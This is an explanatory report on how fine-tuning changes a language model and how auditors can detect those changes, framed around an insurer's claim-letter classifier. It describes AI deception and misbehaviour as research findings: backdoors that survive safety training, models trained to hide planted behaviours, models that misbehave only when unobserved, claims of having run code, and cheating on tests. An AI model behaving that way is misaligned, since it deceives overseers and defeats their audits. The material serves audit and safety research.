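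Biases are usually accidental, but someone can also plant a behaviour on purpose. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally unless a trigger was present, then applied standard safety training. The hidden behaviour often survived, most persistently in the largest models. Later training can therefore improve everything a tester sees while leaving the triggered behaviour unchanged. The layer arithmetic suggests that this happens because training on inputs without the trigger does little to change the response to it. The researchers planted the backdoors after pre-training, so the experiment does not show how easily someone could plant one by putting text on the web.

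### Safety behaviour lost to harmless data

A few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and harmless data can weaken it too, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on different kinds of data, gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They tested the original models the same way for comparison.

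Some of the data came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. After tuning on it, the share of replies with the worst score rose from about 5% to nearly a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama. Data designed to break the safety training did far more damage. Ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught GPT-3.5 Turbo absolute obedience raised its share to more than 80%. Only the Alpaca result shows what can happen to a well-meaning customer.

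Part of the explanation may be that safety training is shallow. Qi and colleagues later found that it acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. A model that opens with "I can't help" will go on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure, here are" will usually go on to answer. Tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, which can weaken refusals without teaching the model anything about harmful subjects.

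Harmless datasets also differ in how much they weaken a model's safety training. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary instruction data for the examples that the model processed most similarly to harmful ones. Tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 of these made it comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after tuning on random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions, which a person checking the data would have no reason to remove.

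*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common such changes are outside the laboratory. Adapters are small additions to a model, such as those LoRA produces. The researchers downloaded 213 of them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, made for two base models with 14 and 12 billion parameters. They tested each tuned model and its base on 1,523 prompts in 13 categories of harm and scored the replies from 1 to 5, as Qi and colleagues had.

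The tuned models were riskier on average in many categories, with relatively large increases for misinformation, cyberattacks and fraud in the 14-billion-parameter model. Both families became safer on average for copyright. In many categories the adapters differed from one another by more than the average change, so the insurer would learn little about its own model from the average.

Tuning often changed little. Yoshida and colleagues call a category "largely unchanged" if its average score moved by less than 0.08. They also report the accuracy of always guessing the most common verdict. That accuracy is the same whether or not the verdicts distinguish "slightly" from "substantially", so the most common verdict is almost certainly "largely unchanged". If so, about 45% of the results were largely unchanged in a comparison covering 172 adapters and four categories. In another comparison, with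 21 adapters and the other nine categories, the figures were 65% for one base model and 54% for the other.

Even these figures may overstate the changes. The political persuasion category has only 20 prompts, so a single reply that goes from refusal to full compliance moves the average by 0.2, well past the threshold. The sample is also not fully representative of everyday tuning, because it includes 17 checkpoints from one group's coding experiments and adapters whose names suggest that safety researchers trained them to refuse more or to misbehave.

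Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the tuning data limited the damage but did not fully restore the original behaviour. They also found that high learning rates and small batches made the damage worse. Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, got better results by leaving the safety instruction out of the prompt during tuning and adding it when people used the model. The insurer could try all of these methods cheaply, but it would have to test refusals separately to know whether they had worked.

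### Emergent misalignment

Tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce many other kinds. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called this *Emergent Misalignment*, in a study since published in *Nature*. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives insecure code with no warning. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, its answers expressed harmful aims, such as wanting AI to rule over people, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o's answers never did.

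Two controls narrow down the cause. Tuning on secure code had no such effect, so training on code is not enough to produce it. Tuning on the same insecure code also had no such effect when only the requests were changed, so that users asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. The effect seems to depend on the model learning to give people something harmful that they did not ask for.

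The tuned model still refused most harmful requests, so this change was different from the one Qi and colleagues found. The effect was weaker on a broader set of questions and in some other models, so the 20% figure is not a general rate.

Researchers have since found part of the internal cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after tuning. One feature that became more active had previously responded to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from the activations of others that had been tuned on different harmful data, which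 reduced their misalignment too.

This evidence is stronger than a feature label alone, because both groups changed the activations and saw the behaviour change. It also links the side effect to pre-training, which teaches a model to imitate many sorts of people, including ones who would hand over sabotaged code. Tuning may fit the examples more easily by strengthening that character in general than by learning a special rule about code. The change to the weights can be small, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-one LoRA adapter.

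It is also fairly easy to reverse. The OpenAI team restored normal behaviour by tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Another remedy builds on the classroom control. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) added an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then left it out afterwards. The instruction already accounted for the bad answers, so training put less pressure on the model's general character to change.

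These findings give no reason to expect that correct labels on claim letters will make the insurer's model malicious. The closest risk would be training it on old files in which staff had knowingly marked urgent letters as routine to meet a target. But the experiments used whole written answers, and a one-word label gives a model much less to learn a character from.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a side effect of tuning that inspecting the training text would probably miss. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list, then tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl 12% of the time before tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students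 tuned on lists from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable rise.

Misalignment passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

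The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. If the numbers had a hidden meaning about owls, they should influence any model that could read them, so this control suggests that the signal is specific to the weights shared by a teacher and student from the same base model.

A short calculation shows how that can work. Let θ be the weights of the shared base model, and suppose that the teacher has slightly different weights, θ + Δ. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. Training the student to copy the teacher's output, with a squared-error loss and a small learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

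ηJᵀJΔ.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step may have a component in the teacher's direction or none, but never one in the opposite direction. This holds for any input, even one unrelated to the trait. The guarantee fails if the student starts from a different base model, because its J is different and most of the gap between the two outputs comes from the difference between the bases.

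Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers small steps and a teacher whose weights have changed. The owl experiment used many steps of ordinary training and a teacher that was given an instruction, so the proof explains the effect but not how large it will be. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, were usually enough to suppress the effect.

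The insurer's own staff wrote its labels, so it has no teacher model to worry about. The risk would arise if it bought artificial letters to make up for having few urgent ones and the vendor had generated them with a tuned copy of the same open-weight model, or if the insurer later used this model to train a smaller one from the same base. Using a generator from an unrelated model family would remove most of the risk.

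### What the claim letters would not reveal

The insurer's tuned model could have properties that don't show when it sorts letters. If it had stopped refusing harmful requests, for example, nobody would notice, because sorting never calls for a refusal. But if another department used the same model next year to draft replies, a customer who asked it to help invent damage for a claim could get a useful answer, where the base model would have declined.

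Other properties would affect the labels, but only on letters that the insurer has not seen. The model may have inherited a tendency to treat letters in one dialect as less serious, and the old files may contain too few of those letters to correct or expose it. A planted trigger would be even harder to find. If the trigger phrase appeared in one letter in 100,000, it would affect about ten letters a year, and there would be only a 2% chance that any of the 2,000 held-out letters contained the phrase.

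The insurer still has the base model, so it can run the same inputs through both the base and tuned models. This can expose a side effect of tuning, because the base model lacks it. An inherited bias is harder to catch this way, since both models may give the same wrong answer.

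## Comparing the tuned model with the base model

The insurer has both the base model and the tuned model, so it can describe only what tuning changed. This is easier than inspecting a foundation model from scratch. Explaining how the tuned model reads English, for example, would be an enormous job, but the insurer can skip it because the base model reads English in much the same way. Researchers call this model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to programmers reviewing the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it.

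The insurer can compare the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, or the probabilities they give to the next token. With LoRA, the difference in weights is the product BA, which the insurer already has in a file of about 4.2 million numbers. The file shows which layers changed most, but its numbers are no easier to interpret than any other weights. Comparing activations or probabilities shows more about what the change does, but the result depends on which text the insurer runs through both models.

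### Activations on unrelated text

Tuning a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a base model and a tuned one, and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position j they calculated

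δ(j) = h_tuned(j) − h_base(j)

and averaged it over all the samples.

Averaging removes the part of the difference that depends on the text. Suppose the vectors had two entries, and the differences on a recipe, a news story and a football report were (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, −0.2) and (0.5, −0.1). The average is (0.5, 0), which is the part of the difference that all three texts share.

Minder and colleagues turned this average vector into words by inserting a scaled copy of it at the end of a prompt that repeats several tokens in turn. The model then tends to continue with a word that the vector represents. They also steered the tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it answered ordinary requests.

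One of their test models had developed a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from lists of numbers alone. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what the tuning had been for. The agent could also ask both models five questions. They tried this on 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

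| Agent | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The comparison clearly helped, but a score of 2 is a low standard. For most of the test models, the agent could reach it by naming the general topic, such as baking, without identifying any of the false facts the model had learned about it.

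The insurer already knows that its training letters are about insurance, so it would learn more from an unexpected word. If "solicitor" ranked near the top, the staff could check whether the model treats a legal letterhead as a sign of urgency.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) suggests passing the average difference through the base model's Jacobian lens as another way to read it.

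### Scores for the next token

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v, they calculate

Δ(v) = score_tuned(v) − score_base(v).

Comparing the tuned model's token scores with the base model's can reveal changes too small to notice in the tuned model's writing. If tuning raised the probability of "chocolate" from one in a million to one in 50,000, the model would still almost never write the word. But the word's score would have risen by about 3 relative to the other tokens, because its probability rose 20-fold and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

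With the settings Kocher and colleagues recommend, the method covers the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts, or 30,000 positions. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token made the list. A further step can group tokens whose scores tend to rise together. On a model tuned on false facts about baking and computer code, this step produced one group of mostly baking words and another of mostly coding words.

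Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers earn high marks in training, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. At 12.5% of positions, "chocolate" was among the 100 tokens that rose most. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be among them 0.1% of the time.

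However, "for" appeared at 7.7% of positions, more often than "copper", which does relate to one of the beliefs. The researchers could tell which word was relevant because they had a list of the beliefs. An auditor without the list would have to investigate both words, and even finding "chocolate" would not show them what the model believes about chocolate.

The top words also depend on the text used. Colour words rose to the top on multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" on maths problems. The insurer should therefore use old claim letters as well as web pages. Its model writes only one-word labels, so "urgent" and "routine" would probably dominate the list, and staff would have to look further down for anything unexpected.

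Diff Mining takes little compute and doesn't require access to a model's activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens, as a base model and its tuned version normally do.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Two models from different developers may have vectors of different lengths, so nobody can simply subtract one model's activations from the other's. A crosscoder gets round this. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with a single list of features and, for each feature, a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's vectors for models A and B are d_A and d_B, the ratio

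‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

is about 0.5 for a feature the models share and close to 1 for one that only A has.

Training favours shared features, because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the list for features specific to each model. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Strengthening or suppressing the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers on topics sensitive in China.

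On artificial data with known differences, reserving features this way found more of them but usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. But the researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve, so training may use some of them even if the models hardly differ.

A crosscoder is probably more than the insurer needs for comparing a model with its own tuned version, since this one took 100 million pairs of activations to train. It would be more useful if the insurer were choosing between two base models or replacing its current base model with a newer design.

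### Training a model to report its own changes

Researchers can also train a model to describe how tuning changed it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each tuned to have a different known behaviour. The researchers then train one extra LoRA adapter that makes every copy state its own behaviour, and attach it to copies it was not trained on.

The insurer is more worried about unplanned changes. Yoshida and colleagues trained an adapter to report these, using the 213 adapters they had downloaded from Hugging Face. The correct answers for training came from the measured changes in each model's safety scores.

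In each layer, an ordinary introspection adapter only adds its own output to the base model's output, Wx, and the tuning's output, BAx. The new adapter takes Wx and BAx as inputs, so it can respond directly to what tuning added. It worked on tuned models and kinds of harm that were not in its training data, and on average it outperformed the ordinary design.

If the adapter reports that refusals have weakened, the insurer can check this with a safety test. A report of no change is less useful, because the adapter may have missed a change.

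### Inspecting the tuned model alone

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an investigator can do without the base model. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

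The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into the model using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, either by training on evasive replies alone or by using KTO, which also penalised replies that gave the behaviour away. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two methods at each stage produced 56 models.

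The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and in most tests had one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing a piece of plain text, prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
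| Writing the user's next message, prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from a given opening, prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, prompts from the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools all used a second model to write a large batch of varied prompts. When the agent was left to write its own prompts, it often didn't, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used that option.

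Tools that read activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on evasive replies, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent identify the behaviour. In a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

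The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and evasive replies, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and KTO. Plain-text continuation did best on the document-trained models, with success rates above 80%, probably because it prompts them to write something like the documents they were trained on.

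The insurer's training is more like the conversations, because each labelled letter is an example of what to do, and no document describes any fault the model picks up. But nobody has trained the insurer's model to hide anything, so the 22.2% figure may be too pessimistic.

None of these tools compared the tuned model with its base, so AuditBench does not measure how much a comparison adds. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that it can add a lot, but their study used different models and a different agent, so its success rates are not comparable with AuditBench's.

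### How quickly a model relearns a behaviour

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it. In the last section, models that had written the plot twists before went back to writing them faster. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

They tune the suspect model for 100 steps on examples of the suspected behaviour, but let training change only a random fraction p of the weights it would normally adjust. They then calculate

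R = (behaviour score after training fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

A high R at a small p suggests that the behaviour was already there. Repeating the test on another model, or on behaviours the suspect model is not thought to have, helps show what counts as high. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. The best p was often 3–10% of the weights, though it varied.

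Kane and colleagues first tried this on five 8-billion-parameter models that misbehave only when told that nobody will review their replies. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones, but limited-parameter tuning succeeded for all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B from the original Qwen model. Those seven had been trained with conversations and KTO, the hardest combination for Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, and the examples were related to the hidden behaviours but not identical to them. But Kane and colleagues had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly, so these were probably easier to distinguish than average.

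The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to produce distressed-sounding replies after several turns of conversation. With 15–25% of the adjustable weights, it learned to do this openly, while two models without the tendency learned it less well. Gemma also needed fewer weights to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds. These comparisons make it less likely that Gemma simply learns everything quickly, or that distress is easy for any model to learn.

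In the other case, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. This comparison is less convincing because developers usually train models not to insult people or promote drugs. That training could slow the learning of both behaviours whether or not the model has a hidden tendency towards them.

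The insurer could use its base model as the comparison. If it suspects that tuning taught the model to mark some letters in dialect as routine, it could write a few hundred examples of this, train 5% of each model's weights on them, and see which model learns faster. The tuned model might learn faster just because it has already been trained to label letters, so the insurer should also train both models on an arbitrary rule, such as marking letters that mention a pet as routine. On the 8-billion-parameter models, each run took 14 to 89 minutes on one graphics processor.

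The insurer has to suspect a behaviour before it can write the examples, and a positive result would not show which letters trigger that behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, nor did they compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Whether the test models are too easy

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately tuned on narrow data, and such models may be unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, and suspect that the readable trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake constantly, even when processing a page about football.

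To test this, they took the tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced them with the base model's. The loss on the tuning documents rose in all three models they tried. In two of them, the loss on ordinary web text fell, as expected if the tuned models had overfitted.

They also found that the trace is weaker when the training data are more varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score was never above 2. Tuning a model to be a general chat assistant left little or no trace. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their 56 models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose less directly.

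Some evidence counters these objections. In tests on Qwen3 1.7B, with up to two unrelated texts mixed in for every tuning document, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio tested. Its lead may be overstated, because Kocher and colleagues used a version of the activation method that multiplies the activation difference by the model's output matrix. Minder and colleagues had found this version weaker than inserting the difference into a prompt. At least one method can detect faults that arose naturally, such as Gemma's distress and Qwen's invented code runs, and most of the adapters Yoshida and colleagues studied came from ordinary users.

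The insurer's tuning is also narrow, since every example is a claim letter. A comparison should therefore reveal the subject easily, but the insurer already knows it, and the subject's strong signal could hide a fainter one from a side effect. Minder and colleagues saw something similar when they compared tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training. The agent could still identify the narrow subject despite everything else that chat training had changed.

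Mixing safety examples into the tuning data, which helps to protect the model's refusals, could also make other changes harder to read.

### A clean comparison

A comparison that finds no difference is evidence, but not proof, that tuning left the model's behavior unchanged. With the recommended settings, Diff Mining looks at only the first 30 tokens of each text, which in a letter may be little more than the address and the greeting. It could miss a change in how the model processes the third paragraph. Only identical weights would prove that the two models behave identically, and tuning has changed the weights.

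Comparing the two models also cannot reveal a fault that they share. Suppose the insurer writes the same letter in standard English and in dialect and, for each version, subtracts each model's score for "routine" from its score for "urgent". A positive result means the model labels the letter urgent.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Tuned model | 0.5 | −0.3 |
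| Change from tuning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Dialect lowers the score by 0.8 in both models, and in the tuned model this is enough to put the letter in the routine pile. The bottom row shows no sign of this bias because tuning raised both scores by the same amount. The insurer can see it by comparing the scores in the tuned model's row, without the base model.

Comparing the tuned model with one from another developer might also expose an inherited fault, if the other model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen's political feature by comparing Qwen with Llama. If they had compared Qwen with a copy of itself tuned on claim letters, both models would probably have had the feature, so it would not have shown up as a difference.

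## Smaller and simpler models

An 8-billion-parameter model is large for choosing between two labels, and the insurer might hope that a smaller one would be easier to inspect. "Use a smaller model" can mean four different things, and each lets the insurer inspect something different.

| Choice | What the insurer would run | What it could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller pre-trained network | A classifier with 300 million weights, tuned on the old letters | The same kinds of parts as before, but fewer of them |
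| A distilled network | A classifier of that size, trained to copy the tuned 8-billion model | The copy, but not how the original works |
| A network built to be legible | A transformer whose training limits its connections or active neurons | Some complete circuits, or the concepts behind a score |
| A model simple enough to read whole | A table of keywords and points | Every rule and its effect on any letter |

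### What small size gives for certain

A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the 300-million-parameter classifier needs about a 27th as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter model. The insurer could run about 27 versions of a letter through the small model, each with a different word changed, using the same amount of computation as one run through the large model.

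A smaller model saves even more computation in experiments on the network's parts. Suppose the classifier has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or about 98,000 neurons, and the engineers want to switch off each one in turn to see which of 2,000 letters change label. At 400 tokens a letter, a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about five and a half days. The 8-billion-parameter model has 459,000 neurons and needs 27 times as much computation per run, so the same experiment would take nearly two years. Testing neurons in pairs is impractical even for the classifier, which has 4.8 billion pairs.

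At two bytes per weight, the classifier takes up 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the large model, and can run on an ordinary office computer. The letters never leave the company, and the model stays the same until the insurer changes it. Both points apply to any downloaded model, but with a small one the insurer can easily store every version it has used and rerun a disputed letter on the version that originally classified it.

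A classifier also cannot write text because its last layer produces only two scores, so weakened refusals would not matter. The insurer could get the same protection by giving the 8-billion-parameter model a two-score output layer.

### Whether smaller means easier to understand

*Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (2025) attributes the difficulty of interpreting language models more to their size than to the complexity of their parts. Reading 100 million weights at one per second would take a little over three years, and the reader would still not know what any of them does. The superposition hypothesis suggests that small models have a drawback, because a network with fewer neurons has less room to keep its features separate.

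An early test found that neither larger nor smaller models were easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image-recognition models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They showed paid participants some images that activated a unit of the network strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest and smallest model tested.

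The models also differed in design and training data, and the largest had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a modest effect of size could have gone unnoticed. The 80% score also came from an easier version of the test, and scores fell sharply when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit. Cammarata, who found broader neurons in his smaller image networks, is more optimistic about large models and reports similarly readable neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

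Larger models need more neurons on each token but a smaller share of their total, according to an unreviewed November 2026 post by inneratom-ai, the group's first on the site. The post covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. To keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

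| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Following a single step means keeping track of much less in the small Gemma model, which has 14,000 neurons and about 98 million pairs of neurons, than in the large one, which has 286,000 neurons and about 41 billion pairs. But the average neuron in the small model is needed on 37.9% of tokens, compared with 21.5% in the large one, which makes it harder to describe briefly. These figures don't show whether a person can understand the neurons. The larger model also predicts text better, so some of its extra neurons presumably do things the smaller one cannot.

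### Copying a large model into a small one

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The insurer could run 500,000 old letters that nobody ever labelled through its tuned 8-billion model, then train the classifier on the resulting probabilities. If the teacher gives a letter a probability t of being urgent and the student gives it s, the training loss is

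−t ln s − (1 − t) ln(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = t. A letter with t = 0.55 teaches the student that the case is close, which a plain label of "urgent" would not.

This gives the insurer far more training examples than its staff could label, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher marks letters in dialect as routine, the student may train on thousands of letters with that error. If both networks started from the same base model, the student might also pick up traits unrelated to the letters, as in the owl experiment.

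Distillation does not make the teacher easier to inspect. The student may reach the same label by different steps, so a circuit found in the student may not exist in the teacher. Even if the two agree on 99% of letters, they will disagree on 10,000 of the million that arrive in a year. The insurer should therefore test the student separately rather than rely on the teacher's results.

### Networks trained to be readable

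In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to train transformers that are easier to read. The researchers trained models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the entries at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron ends up with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

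Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

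The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When they lengthened the lists, the full model failed as predicted. The insurer's claims manager wants to be able to predict mistakes on storm-damage letters that have not arrived yet.

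Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Removing more connections from a model of a given size makes it more readable but less capable. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both readability and capability, so the more readable network is often the larger one. The researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described doing so as difficult in November 2026.

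A small, readable circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, though the model had no reason to have learned the task. The search had in effect built a new mechanism by removing the right parts of the model.

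Drori found a similar problem with a sensible task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Because the examples always paired a man with a woman, a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The search often found a circuit that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, though the full model put an average probability of 81% on the right word. Drori attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training, and thinks circuits may be more faithful if removed parts are held at their average, as in the original method, than if they are set to zero, as in this replication.

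Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this search by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. Rules passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short rule.

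A network can also be sparse in its activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer, only eight of which could be active on any token. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether that neuron would be active in a new passage 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. When Korznikov and colleagues distilled the sparse feed-forward computation into a dense version, each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Distilling a model into a more compact one can therefore make its parts harder to interpret.

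Two other projects work at about the size of the insurer's model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train an existing 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to take information from fewer earlier positions. The model kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they tested, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The insurer could apply this method to a model it already has, but the feed-forward neurons would stay dense and the insurer would have to test the labels again.

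Guide Labs built readable concepts into a new 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of concepts between the main network and the output, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each word is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The insurer could see, for example, that "water damage" added 1.2 to the score for "urgent", but not how the main network got from the letter to that concept, because that part is still an ordinary large transformer. By the company's own measurements, Steerling performs within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

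### Models that a person can read whole

The insurer could also sort letters without a network, using a table of points.

| The letter mentions | Points |
|---|---|
| An injury | 3 |
| No heating, water or electricity | 3 |
| Water coming into the house | 3 |
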